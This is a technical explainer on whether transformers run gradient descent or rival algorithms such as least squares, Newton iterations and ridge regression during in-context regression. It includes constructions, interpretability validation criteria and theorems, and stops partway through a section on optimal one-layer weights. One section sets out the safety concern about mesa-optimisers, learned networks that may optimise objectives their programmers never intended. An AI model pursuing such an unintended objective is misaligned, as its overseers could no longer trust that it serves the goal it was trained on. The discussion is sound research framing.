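# Verifying that a neural network runs a known algorithm at inference time

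## What it means to say that a network runs a known algorithm

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets by repeated correction on data. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to turn an input into an output. Researchers sometimes claim afterwards to have recognised that method as a procedure mathematicians already knew. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the mechanisms inside networks, gives the example of a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might solve such sums with carries, but the network used a strategy based on the Fourier transform, and researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

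A more disputed example concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Since 2022, several groups have claimed that transformers learn from the examples in a prompt by internally running gradient descent, the standard method for training networks. Like the previous example, this is an implementation claim, which means it is a claim that a network's internal computation follows the steps of a named algorithm, not just that the network gives the same answers as the algorithm.

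### How a fixed network can learn

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. The input enters as vectors (lists of numbers), each layer transforms them in turn, and the last layer produces the output. The intermediate vectors, called activations, vary with the input, but the weights stay the same.

A transformer keeps one vector for each position in its input, and its attention layers move information between positions. From each vector an attention layer computes three more, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The result at position $i$ is a weighted sum of the values,

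$$a_i=\sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i\cdot k_j)\,v_j ,$$

where the softmax function turns the match between the query and each key into positive weights that add up to 1. Linear self-attention, which most of the proofs in this field use, leaves the softmax out. After the attention step a small feed-forward network transforms each position separately.

In-context learning is when a model improves at a task by using examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, a language model that reads a few countries, each followed by its capital, will complete the next line with that country's capital. To study this under controlled conditions, researchers replace the words with numbers. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, a 2022 study of simple function classes, used prompts of the form $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\dots,x_{\text{query}}$, with 20-dimensional inputs and targets $y_i=w\cdot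 x_i$. Each prompt had a newly drawn hidden vector $w$, so the network could not store the answer in its weights during training and had to work out $w$, or something that serves the same purpose, from the examples.

Gradient descent does this job by repeated small corrections. It starts from a guess for $w$, measures the error with a loss such as

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2 ,$$

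and replaces $w$ by $w-\eta\nabla L(w)$. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Ordinary training applies this rule, or a close relative, to the network's own weights. The claim about in-context learning concerns a much smaller object, the vector $w$ of a linear model that exists only while the network processes the prompt.

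A spreadsheet with fixed formulas can fit a line to whatever data someone types into it, and a forward pass could do the same, with the weights as formulas and the activations as cells. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) investigates the hypothesis that the network encodes a small model in its activations and trains that model as it computes them. As the LessWrong essay *Gradient descent in activation space* explains, a gradient descent loop written out in full is a chain of successive updates, and a stack of layers has the same form. For linear regression the resemblance is closer, because the prediction after one gradient step from zero weights is a sum of targets weighted by dot products, and attention computes sums of that kind.

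### Two datasets

A matching answer is stronger evidence on some prompts than on others. For example, datasets A and B each have two examples and are paired with the same query, $(0,1)$. Dataset A has inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with targets 2 and 3. Dataset B has inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ with targets 2 and 5.

Suppose the candidate algorithm, the procedure the network is hypothesized to run, is a single gradient step on $L$ from $w=(0,0)$ with learning rate 2. This step gives $w=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, with $\eta/n=1$ here. On A, $w=2(1,0)+3(0,1)=(2,3)$, so the prediction for the query is 3. On B, $w=2(1,0)+5(1,1)=(7,5)$, so the prediction is 5. Least squares, the linear fit with the smallest total squared error, gives $w=(2,3)$ on both datasets because that vector fits all the examples exactly, so it predicts 3 on both.

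A network that answers 3 on dataset A could therefore be running either algorithm. On B, an answer of 5 is evidence for the gradient step, and an answer of 3 is evidence for least squares. The inputs in A are perpendicular and of length 1, so each target depends on only one coordinate of $w$, and a single step at this rate gets both right. In B the inputs overlap, and the step attributes the whole target of 5 to each coordinate of $(1,1)$. Testing more prompts with perpendicular, unit-length inputs like those in A would not help distinguish the two algorithms.

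### The candidates for in-context regression

Researchers have proposed five main kinds of procedure for this task, including least squares and the single gradient step. In the formulas below, $X$ is the matrix whose rows are the example inputs, $y$ is the list of targets, and $S=X^\top X$.

- Gradient descent repeats the step above as often as needed. The number of steps grows in proportion to the condition number of $S$, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, so it is slow when some directions in the data vary much less than others.
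- Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix $P$ before the step, $w'=w-P\nabla L(w)$. A suitable $P$ lengthens the step in the slow directions.
- Least squares computes $w=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$ directly, with a pseudo-inverse where the inverse does not exist. The inversion needs division, whereas gradient descent reaches the same result by repeated multiplication and addition, as *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) points out.
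- Newton-type methods approximate the inverse in stages, with $M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k$ and $w_k=M_kX^\top y$. Each stage squares the remaining error, so the number of stages grows only with the logarithm of the condition number. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that trained transformers resemble this method more than gradient descent.
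- Bayesian averaging starts from the distribution of tasks seen in training and predicts the average answer, giving more weight to tasks that fit the examples better. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) derives this average as the prediction with the smallest expected squared error.

The form of Bayesian averaging depends on the training tasks. If the tasks come from a finite list, it is a weighted mean over that list. If the hidden vectors come from a standard normal distribution and the targets are noisy, it is the same as ridge regression, $w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$, where $\lambda$ is the variance of the noise. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) compares the two cases as idealised predictors. Without noise, $\lambda$ is zero and ridge regression becomes least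 squares. Two candidate algorithms with different names can therefore be the same function on a given class of prompts.

The datasets make the problem concrete:

| Procedure | Prediction on A | Prediction on B |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, learning rate 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Twenty gradient steps, learning rate 1 | 3.00 | 2.98 |
| One preconditioned step, second row of $P$ equal to $(-12/11,\ 30/11)$ | 3 | 3 |
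| Least squares | 3 | 3 |
| Newton's iteration, ten stages from $M_0=S/\lambda_{\max}(S)^2$ | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Bayesian averaging, standard normal prior, noise variance 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

An answer of 3 on dataset B rules out a single gradient step at this learning rate, but not gradient descent in general, which gets within 0.02 of the least squares answer after twenty steps at a lower rate. Preconditioned gradient descent also remains possible, because its matrix has two free entries that affect this query, enough to fit two answers. If the first target in A is changed from 2 to 4, the same matrix predicts about 1.9, while least squares still predicts 3. A test of a candidate algorithm with adjustable parameters has to fix them beforehand, or at least use more prompts than there are parameters.

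### Outputs, steps and components

The weakest claim is an output match, meaning that the network and the algorithm give the same answers. In-context learning lends itself to this comparison because, as *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) observes, on the surface it behaves like any standard learning algorithm, taking in a dataset and producing predictions. Akyürek and colleagues compare predictors partly by the average squared difference between their answers, and they note that this measures agreement regardless of the algorithm behind the answers. An output match may be all someone needs to forecast the network's answers on similar prompts. But Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, stress that two models can behave identically while one relies on a sound computation and the other on a brittle shortcut, and the difference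 shows only when the inputs change.

A step match also requires the algorithm's intermediate quantities to occur inside the network, in the right order. If a network runs the single gradient step on dataset B, the vector $(7,5)$ should be recoverable from its activations before the answer 5 appears. If it runs least squares, the vector $(2,3)$ should be recoverable instead. Recovering a quantity does not show that the network uses it, since activations can carry information that later layers do not use.

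A component match specifies the parts of the network that carry out each step of the algorithm, and so implies how the output should change when someone alters those parts. Suppose a researcher overwrites $(7,5)$ with $(7,4)$ at the place where the network supposedly stores the result of its gradient step. The network's prediction for the query $(0,1)$ should then fall from 5 to 4. If it stays at 5, the vector stored there did not produce the answer.

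Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, turn these differences into conditions a researcher can check. They divide the network and the proposed program into the same number of successive parts and require translations in both directions between the network's activations and the program's variables. Two conditions compare the network's internal values with the program's, one for each part on its own and one for the whole chain from the input up to that part. The other two put the program's values back into the network, again for each part and for the whole chain, and require the final output to stay the same. The whole chain has to be checked because errors accumulate across parts. Ten parts that each go wrong on 1 percent of inputs can together go wrong on as many as 10 percent. Even a network that passes all four tests may fit some other program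 equally well, a problem called non-identifiability.

### Which networks the claim covers

Claims of equal strength can differ in which networks they cover. "Transformers can implement gradient descent" may mean that some setting of the weights does so, that training on regression prompts produces such a setting, or that language models pretrained on ordinary text work this way when they learn a task from a prompt.

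Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, criticize the literature for conflating these readings. They distinguish two hypotheses. The first is that, for a given task, there exist transformer weights that make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that the equivalence holds for any weights that result from pretraining and for any well-defined task. The first concerns what the architecture can express, so it could be true even if no training run ever found those weights. The second is so broad that a counterexample from one pretrained model on one task could refute it, and a defender would do better to specify the models and tasks.

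Shen and colleagues group hand-built weights with networks trained directly on the regression task, but only the trained networks are evidence about what training finds. Neither kind settles what language models do. A network trained for regression receives only pairs of inputs and targets in a constant format, and the prompt contains everything it needs to answer. A language model that completes a list of capitals already has the capitals in its weights. *Gradient descent in activation space* argues that the examples mostly show which question is being asked, and that it is far from obvious how gradient descent would solve that kind of problem.

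How closely a network is shown to match an algorithm is separate from which networks the result applies to. Hand-built weights can give a perfect component match, because their author knows what every part does, but may not describe any network that anyone has trained. Comparing a language model's in-context answers with its answers after further training covers the systems people use, but it can show an output match at best.

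### Why safety researchers took notice

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly within the system. A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that is an optimiser. Because the definition concerns internal structure, a bottle cap is not an optimiser. It keeps water in the bottle, but its designer did the search for a way to do so.

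Safety researchers cared about the gradient-descent claim because a mesa-optimiser might perform powerful optimisation that its programmers never intended, for a different objective from the one they trained it on. Gradient descent inside a forward pass looked like a real example of mesa-optimisation, which researchers had mostly discussed in theory.

Whether a network that runs gradient descent is a mesa-optimiser depends on how much of the algorithm it contains. In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues claimed that trained transformers run gradient descent. The researcher davidad, quoted in an Alignment Forum post about their paper, called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". In the comments on that post, nostalgebraist objected that the network has no explicit objective, because it only computes the gradient step for squared error and nobody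 could redirect it to a different loss. On this view, the network implements "gradient descent on squared error" as one indivisible procedure and does not contain a general optimiser that happens to be working on squared error. The objection seems right under Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimiser, but it doesn't affect the claim that the network implements gradient descent. Von Oswald also commented, and limited his claim to transformers that consist only of self-attention and to the simple problems his group had studied.

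### What a testable claim has to state

Lee and colleagues ask that claims about a network's mechanism be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove them wrong. "The network does something like gradient descent" does not meet that standard. A claim has to specify the algorithm, including its starting point, learning rate and number of steps. Without those details, the first two rows of the table above both count as gradient descent, even though they differ by 2 on dataset B. The claim also has to specify which intermediate quantities should occur in the network and where. A researcher who claims only that the outputs match can omit the intermediate quantities, but should then avoid the word "implements".

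Palumbo and colleagues define the validity of an interpretation relative to a stated distribution of inputs, so a description can be valid on one distribution and fail on another. For example, the single gradient step and least squares will look alike on a distribution that rarely produces overlapping inputs.

In regression, the tolerance has two parts. The first is how far apart two predictions can be and still count as equal, which Palumbo and colleagues avoid having to decide by requiring discrete outputs. The second is how often the network may fail to match the algorithm. They estimate the actual violation rate by counting violations on a test set and computing a confidence interval. If 300 random prompts produce no violations, the true rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but only for prompts from the same distribution.

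For the running example, a complete claim might go as follows. On prompts with two examples, whose inputs come from a two-dimensional standard normal distribution, a particular network takes one gradient step from zero with learning rate 2. The vector $\sum_i y_i x_i$ appears after the network's first attention layer, and the network's predictions lie within 0.1 of the algorithm's on at least 99 percent of these prompts.

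Researchers must also state in advance what would refute the claim. Here, a miss rate clearly above 1 percent would refute it, and so would an output that failed to change on many prompts when someone overwrote the vector that supposedly produces it. A single answer of 3 on dataset B would not refute it, because the tolerance allows occasional misses.

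## Proofs that some set of weights can run the algorithm

The most direct way to show that a transformer can run gradient descent is to write down weights that make it do so. These weights, together with a proof that they work, are called a construction. A construction shows only that suitable weights exist.

### A gradient step as a change to the data

Proposition 1 of *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022; published in full 2023) gives the shortest construction for gradient descent. The construction has to work around the fact that gradient descent changes a vector $w$, while a forward pass has no $w$ to change, only one vector for each position in the prompt.

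The solution is to move the change from the model to the data. One gradient step from a starting vector $w_0$ changes it by

$$\Delta w=-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_0\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i .$$

After the step, the model's error on example $i$ is

$$(w_0+\Delta w)\cdot x_i-y_i \;=\; w_0\cdot x_i-(y_i-\Delta w\cdot x_i).$$

The right-hand side is the old model's error against a new target, $y_i-\Delta w\cdot x_i$. Changing the model with the targets fixed therefore gives the same errors as keeping the old model and subtracting $\Delta w\cdot x_i$ from each target. On dataset B, where $\Delta w=(7,5)$, the new model predicts 7 and 12 for targets of 2 and 5, so it is off by 5 and 7. The old model predicts 0 for both, so it is also off by 5 and 7 against the changed targets, $-5$ and $-7$.

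### One attention layer makes the change

In Proposition 1 each example occupies one position, whose vector lists the input followed by the target, $e_i=(x_i,y_i)$. The query's vector has $-w_0\cdot x_{\text{query}}$ where the target would be. A linear self-attention layer updates every position by

$$e_j\leftarrow e_j+P\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\,(k_i\cdot q_j),\qquad k_i=W_Ke_i,\quad q_j=W_Qe_j,\quad v_i=W_Ve_i ,$$

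where the projection matrix $P$ acts on the weighted sum before the layer adds it to the old vector. For targets that are single numbers, the matrices are

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\w_0^\top&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{n}I .$$

The key and query matrices keep the input and erase the target, so the match $k_i\cdot q_j$ is just $x_i\cdot x_j$. The value matrix erases the input and puts the starting model's error, $w_0\cdot x_i-y_i$, in the target's place. The layer therefore adds

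$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_0\cdot x_i-y_i)(x_i\cdot x_j)=-\Delta w\cdot x_j$$

to the last entry of position $j$ and leaves the input alone. This is exactly the required subtraction. At the query, the last entry becomes $-(w_0+\Delta w)\cdot x_{\text{query}}$, which is the new model's prediction with the wrong sign, and a final output matrix can multiply it by $-1$.

For dataset B the starting vector is zero and $\eta/n=1$, so $P$ is the identity matrix.

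| Position | Vector before | Last entry of the value | Match with the query | Vector after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | $(1,0,2)$ | $-2$ | 0 | $(1,0,-5)$ |
| Second example | $(1,1,5)$ | $-5$ | 1 | $(1,1,-7)$ |
| Query | $(0,1,0)$ | none | none | $(0,1,-5)$ |

The query receives $(-2)\cdot 0+(-5)\cdot 1=-5$. After the sign change the layer outputs 5, the answer of the single gradient step.

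A second layer with the same matrices takes a second step. The values are now 5 and 7, so the query's entry rises from $-5$ to 2 and the prediction becomes $-2$. Gradient descent does the same, moving from $(7,5)$ to $(-5,-2)$. Each step overshoots because a learning rate of 2 is too large for this dataset. A stack of $k$ layers runs $k$ steps, whether or not they improve the prediction.

The layer never writes the vector $(7,5)$ into any position. The query's position contains only the product of that vector with the query. Someone who knew the construction could work out $(7,5)$ by comparing positions, since the target at $(1,0)$ fell by 7 and the entry at $(0,1)$ fell by 5. But a search for the vector at the query's position would fail, even though the layer runs the algorithm exactly.

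### What the proof assumes

The sum above excludes the query's own key and value. If it included them, the value would be $2w_0\cdot x_{\text{query}}$, which treats the prediction as an error even though the query has no target. The exclusion matters little because the extra term is zero when $w_0$ is zero.

Leaving out the softmax matters more. Restoring it while keeping the same matrices turns the query's matches of 0 and 1 into weights of 0.27 and 0.73, and changes the answer on dataset B from 5 to 4.19. With softmax weights, the layer can only average the targets. A gradient step from zero instead adds up the targets, and subtracts any target whose input points away from the query.

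Von Oswald and colleagues propose a repair with two attention heads, which are separate attention computations within one layer. For a small match $s$, $e^s\approx 1+s$, so a head's weights are roughly the wanted matches plus a constant. A second head with the opposite sign can remove the constant. They treat the two softmax denominators as equal, but the denominators differ enough to matter. The difference effectively subtracts the average match from every match. On dataset B the average match is 1/2, and a repaired layer with very small matches, scaled back up afterwards, would output $-\tfrac12\cdot 2+\tfrac12\cdot 5=1.5$. With many examples whose inputs are spread evenly around zero, the average match is close to zero and the repair works much better.

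The construction also needs each input and its target in the same vector, whereas prompts usually put them at separate positions. Proposition 3 of the same work proves, by giving the weights, that an earlier attention layer, with or without softmax, can copy each target into the vector of the input before it. The layer finds the right neighbour using position codes, which are numbers that mark where in the prompt each vector stands. With this extra layer, one gradient step takes two layers.

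The projection matrix $P=\frac{\eta}{n}I$ depends on the number of examples $n$, but a network's weights cannot change with the length of the prompt. Shen and colleagues ask how a model would arrive at the right $P$ and point out that its entries become infinite for a prompt with no examples. A constant matrix $P=cI$ avoids the infinity. The layer then runs gradient descent on the sum of the squared errors instead of their average, and with no examples it adds nothing. But the size of the step then grows with the number of examples. If dataset B appears twice in one prompt, gradient descent on the averaged loss still predicts 5, while a layer with $P=I$ outputs 10. So the proposition holds exactly for prompts of one length, and for other lengths the layer uses a learning rate that people would not normally choose.

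Many different weights produce the same output. Only the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$ affect the output, and doubling $W_V$ while halving $W_K$ leaves it unchanged. Rotating the keys and queries together also leaves it unchanged but fills $W_K$ with non-zero numbers, which matters for any comparison with real language models, whose weights are much less sparse. A fair comparison with a trained layer has to use the products and correct for their scale. This is harder in deeper networks, because the scaling of one layer affects the next.

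### A longer construction on a standard transformer

Akyürek and colleagues avoid several of these assumptions. Their transformer has softmax attention, feed-forward networks and layer normalisation, an operation that subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Inputs and targets stand at separate positions. The proof first shows that a single layer can carry out any one of four operations:

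- copy entries from one position to another;
- multiply two matrices stored at the same position;
- divide stored entries by a stored number;
- add fixed linear combinations of stored entries.

An algorithm then becomes a list of operations, with a layer for each.

Each operation needs some ingenuity. To copy from one particular position, the weights make its match so large that the softmax gives it nearly all the weight. Multiplication relies on the curvature of GeLU, the smooth nonlinear function in the feed-forward network. For small $a$ and $b$,

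$$\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\bigl(\mathrm{GeLU}(a+b)-\mathrm{GeLU}(a)-\mathrm{GeLU}(b)\bigr)\approx ab .$$

The formula gives 0.0099 instead of 0.01 when $a=b=0.1$, but 0.11 instead of 4 when $a=b=2$, so the weights have to scale the inputs down first and scale the result back up afterwards. The construction is therefore approximate, but the error can be made as small as the computer's precision allows.

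For one gradient step on one example, the network copies $x_1$ to the position of $y_1$, computes $w\cdot x_1$, subtracts $y_1$, and multiplies the error by $x_1$ to get the gradient. It then subtracts a multiple of the gradient from $w$, copies the new vector $w'$ to the query's position, and computes $w'\cdot x_{\text{query}}$. The width (the number of entries in each position's vector) is proportional to the input dimension $d$. Each example takes a constant number of layers, so the number of layers for one pass through $n$ examples is proportional to $n$. Unlike the single linear layer, this network writes out the updated vector in full.

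It also runs a different algorithm, though both are called gradient descent. The linear layer takes one step on all the examples together, whereas this construction updates $w$ after each example. On dataset B, with the same step size of 1 per example, the vector goes from $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$ and then to $(5,3)$, so the prediction is 3. With the examples reversed, the vector goes to $(5,5)$ and then to $(2,5)$, and the prediction is 5. An answer of 3 would count against one construction of gradient descent and in favour of another, but it is also the least squares answer.

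### Constructions for rival algorithms

The same four operations suffice for ridge regression. Solving for $w$ directly requires the inverse of $X^\top X+\lambda I$, but $X^\top X$ is a sum of terms $x_ix_i^\top$, one for each example. The Sherman–Morrison formula updates an inverse when one such term comes in,

$$(A+xx^\top)^{-1}=A^{-1}-\frac{A^{-1}xx^\top A^{-1}}{1+x^\top A^{-1}x},$$

and it needs only multiplication, subtraction and division by a single number. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a transformer can make one such update with a constant number of layers, and they stack the layers for further examples. Because the network has to store a $d\times d$ matrix, its width grows with $d^2$. On dataset B with $\lambda=1$, two updates lead to $w=(1.8,1.6)$ and a prediction of 1.6.

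Newton-type iterations, the candidate that Fu and colleagues favour, need even less. One stage, $M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k$, takes two matrix multiplications and one linear combination. Akyürek and colleagues state their theorems for gradient descent and ridge regression, but their operations can also be combined to implement Newton-type iterations. One attention layer averages the products $x_ix_i^\top$ over the examples, which gives $S$ up to a constant factor. Each stage then takes three layers, and the width again grows with $d^2$.

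A variant of the linear attention layer that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++ goes part of the way towards Newton's method with almost no extra computation. They change the value and projection matrices so that the layer also replaces each input $x_j$ with $(I-\gamma S)x_j$ while it takes the gradient step. This changes the eigenvalues of $S$ from $\lambda$ to $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, which shrinks the large ones most. On dataset B, with $\gamma=0.2$, the condition number falls from 6.9 to 1.8, so later gradient steps converge much faster. The matrix $I-\gamma S$ has the same form as the result of one Newton stage that starts from a multiple of the identity, so the distinction between gradient descent and Newton's method is already unclear after one layer.

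*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* reaches least squares itself, for problems with one input variable and an intercept. The prediction at a query point $u$ is

$$\hat y(u)=\bar y+\frac{C}{V}(u-\bar x),$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are averages, $V$ is the variance of the inputs and $C$ is their covariance with the targets. Linear attention can compute everything here except the division by $V$, and layer normalisation supplies that.

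The network has two layers, two heads and a width of only 4. Its first layer subtracts the averages. In the second layer, one head computes $C(x-\bar x)$ and the other computes $V$, which together give each position a vector of the form

$$(V,\ \varepsilon,\ -\varepsilon,\ -V),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{C(x-\bar x)}{\sqrt2\,RN}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples and $R$ is a very large constant that makes $\varepsilon$ tiny. The entries have mean zero and a standard deviation of almost exactly $V/\sqrt2$. Layer normalisation divides by this standard deviation, so the third entry becomes $-\frac{1}{RN}\cdot\frac{C}{V}(x-\bar x)$. The layer then adds its own input, whose third entry at the query is $-\frac{1}{RN}\,\bar y$ because the query's target is set to zero and the first layer has subtracted the average. The output weights multiply the sum by $-RN$, which cancels the factor $\frac{1}{RN}$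 and, as in Proposition 1, corrects the sign.

This construction's attention layers sum over every position, including the query, so the query's input distorts the averages. With ten examples and a query at $u=2$, the computed mean of the inputs is too high by 0.2. The proof therefore assumes that $N$ is large. The weights also contain $N$, as the matrix $P$ does in Proposition 1.

| Algorithm | Construction | Size | Prediction on dataset B |
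|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step on all examples | von Oswald and colleagues | one linear attention layer | 5 |
| Gradient steps on one example at a time | Akyürek and colleagues | constant number of layers per example, width proportional to $d$ | 3 or 5, depending on the order |
| Ridge regression, $\lambda=1$ | Akyürek and colleagues | constant number of layers per example, width proportional to $d^2$ | 1.6 |
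| Newton-type iteration, ten stages | put together from the operations of Akyürek and colleagues | three layers per stage, width proportional to $d^2$ | 3.00 |
| Least squares through layer normalisation | *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* | two layers, width 4 | does not apply, as it takes one input variable |

Transformers can run every algorithm in the table, so a construction for one of them is little evidence that a trained network uses it. The constructions also can't rule out an algorithm in a network that is too small for them, because Akyürek and colleagues present their results as upper bounds, meaning that a given number of layers and entries is enough. A network too shallow for the Newton construction might still run Newton's method in a way that needs fewer layers and that nobody has written down. Ruling out an algorithm by size would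 require a proof that no network of that size can run it.

Constructions are still useful. Older theorems showed that large enough transformers can approximate almost any function, but they generally required very deep networks or very high precision. Akyürek and colleagues argue that their much smaller bounds bring theory closer to the networks people train. Von Oswald and colleagues argue that their construction, a single layer with four simple matrices, gives a template to compare with trained weights. They doubt that training would find the longer construction. It is reasonable to look for simpler constructions first, but confirming that a network uses one requires examining its trained weights.

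In the simplest construction, the linear layer's weighted sum of targets, when it starts from zero, can be described either as a step of gradient descent or as what statisticians call kernel smoothing. Both descriptions specify the same arithmetic for one layer, so no experiment on that layer could decide between them. Von Oswald and colleagues reply that the smoothing view applies only to a single layer, because deeper networks can keep changing the targets and so reduce a loss step by step.

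### Identities that hold for any weights

Some well-known results look like constructions but are algebraic identities. A simple test is to replace the weights with random numbers. An identity still holds, but Proposition 1 fails because random matrices do not compute the error $w_0\cdot x_i-y_i$.

The dual form, which Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, apply to language models, is an identity of this kind. It begins with an uncontroversial fact about ordinary training. When gradient descent trains a linear layer with starting weights $W_0$, it adds a matrix $\Delta W=\sum_i\epsilon_i x_i^\top$, where $x_i$ is a training input and $\epsilon_i$ is the error signal for the corresponding output, multiplied by minus the learning rate. For a new input $x$ the trained layer gives

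$$(W_0+\Delta W)x=W_0x+\sum_i\epsilon_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

The last term is linear attention, with the error signals as values, the training inputs as keys and $x$ as the query.

Dai and colleagues read the equation in the other direction. They remove the softmax from an attention head, which they describe as an approximation for ease of qualitative analysis, and separate the examples in the prompt from the query text. Attention to the query text alone gives $W_{\text{ZSL}}\,q$, where ZSL stands for zero-shot learning, the case without examples. Attention to the examples adds

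$$\sum_i W_Vx_i\,\bigl((W_Kx_i)\cdot q\bigr)=\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}\,q,\qquad \Delta W_{\text{ICL}}=\sum_i (W_Vx_i)(W_Kx_i)^\top .$$

The examples thus have the same effect on the head as adding $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ to its zero-shot matrix. Dai and colleagues call the vectors $W_Vx_i$ meta-gradients and conclude that in-context learning is a kind of implicit finetuning, or further training, on the examples.

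The algebra is correct for a linear head, but the name "meta-gradient" suggests that $W_Vx_i$ plays the role of $\epsilon_i$, which in ordinary training comes from the error on a task. The derivation does not require $W_Vx_i$ to be related to any error. On dataset B, a head could ignore the targets and give every example the value 1. It would still have a dual form, with the implicit weight update $\Delta W=(1,0)+(1,1)=(2,1)$, but it would learn nothing about the task, because it would output 1 for the query whatever the targets were.

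Above the first layer of a deep model, the vectors for the query text depend on the examples, because earlier layers have mixed them in. The matrix $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ computed from those vectors therefore differs from the one the model would have without examples.

Dai and colleagues also give evidence beyond the algebra. They find that in-context learning and finetuning share several properties, including the order in which the examples have their effect and the restriction of that effect to keys and values. This agreement is weak support, because they set up the finetuning to have both of these properties. They also measured similarities between the two in pretrained models, and they used the analogy to design an attention layer with momentum, a standard addition to gradient descent that carries over part of earlier updates. They report that this layer outperforms ordinary attention, which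 is a good reason to regard the dual form as a source of ideas. The result does not show what the unmodified layer computes, because a modified layer can work better for many reasons.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove a more general identity, which needs neither linear attention nor a regression task. Let $a$ be the output of an attention layer for some query without the context, and $a+\delta$ its output with the context. The feed-forward network that follows begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix $W$. Now define

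$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}.$$

Since $a^\top a=\|a\|^2$, we have $(W+\Delta W)a=Wa+W\delta=W(a+\delta)$. The network therefore gives the same output whether it receives the context or has the changed weights and no context. This requires only that $a$ is not zero. Of all the changes to $W$ that satisfy $(W+\Delta W)a=W(a+\delta)$, this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

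The identity follows solely from the fact that a matrix can always turn one non-zero vector into another, so it holds even for an untrained network and a prompt of gibberish. The change to $W$ also depends on the query. Suppose that $W$ is the identity matrix and the context moves one query's vector from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The change for that query adds the first entry to the second. If another query has the vector $(2,0)$ with or without the context, the same change would wrongly turn it into $(2,2)$. A learning algorithm normally produces one model for all queries, just as the gradient step on dataset B produces $(7,5)$ regardless of the query.

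Dherin and colleagues show that adding the context's tokens one at a time gives a sequence of weight matrices that has the form of gradient descent, with a new loss at each step. They acknowledge that this form means little by itself. Any sequence of additive changes can be written this way if the loss at each step is a linear function with the required slope. For example, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 produces the sequence 3, 7, 1 if the loss is $-4W$ at the first step and $6W$ at the second. No network behaviour could conflict with a description this flexible, so it fails the falsifiability test that Lee and colleagues set for claims about mechanisms.

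Dherin and colleagues call the weight update "implicit" because it is equivalent to the forward pass but never takes place on the hardware, so they do not claim to have found the steps that the network carries out. They value the formula for two other uses. It measures how much each token of the context contributes, which is zero for a token that leaves the attention output unchanged. It also suggests a way to compress prompts by replacing the separate weight changes for different queries with one fixed change that approximates them. An exact identity is an advantage for both uses because it applies to any network.

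They recover least squares only through a construction like Proposition 1, in which they choose particular weights. For linear attention followed by a single linear layer, they give key, query, value and output matrices that make the implicit update equal one gradient step on the squared error over all the examples.

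## Theorems about which algorithm training should produce

Constructions don't establish which weights training should produce. That depends on which weights minimize the training loss and whether gradient descent reaches them. In 2023, three groups answered these questions for a single layer of linear attention, and all found that the weights implement a gradient step like the one in Proposition 1.

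The loss in these theorems is the layer's expected squared error over random regression prompts with $n$ normally distributed inputs. It depends only on the layer's weights, so finding its global minimum (the weights with the lowest possible loss) is a mathematical problem that requires no training run.

### The best weights for one layer

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, assume that the inputs and the hidden vector are standard normal and that the targets contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Their Theorem 1 states that every global minimum of the loss gives the answer

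$$\hat y=\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}}),$$

which is one gradient step from zero on the summed squared error. They express $\eta$ as a ratio of two expectations, which works out to $1/(n+d+1+\sigma^2)$ for inputs of dimension $d$.

For given examples, the layer's answer is linear in the query, so the layer in effect computes a vector from the examples and takes its dot product with the query. The first step of the proof is to rewrite the loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between this vector and the ridge regression solution, which is the best possible vector. The layer cannot produce the ridge solution, because that requires inverting a matrix and the layer can only multiply and add.

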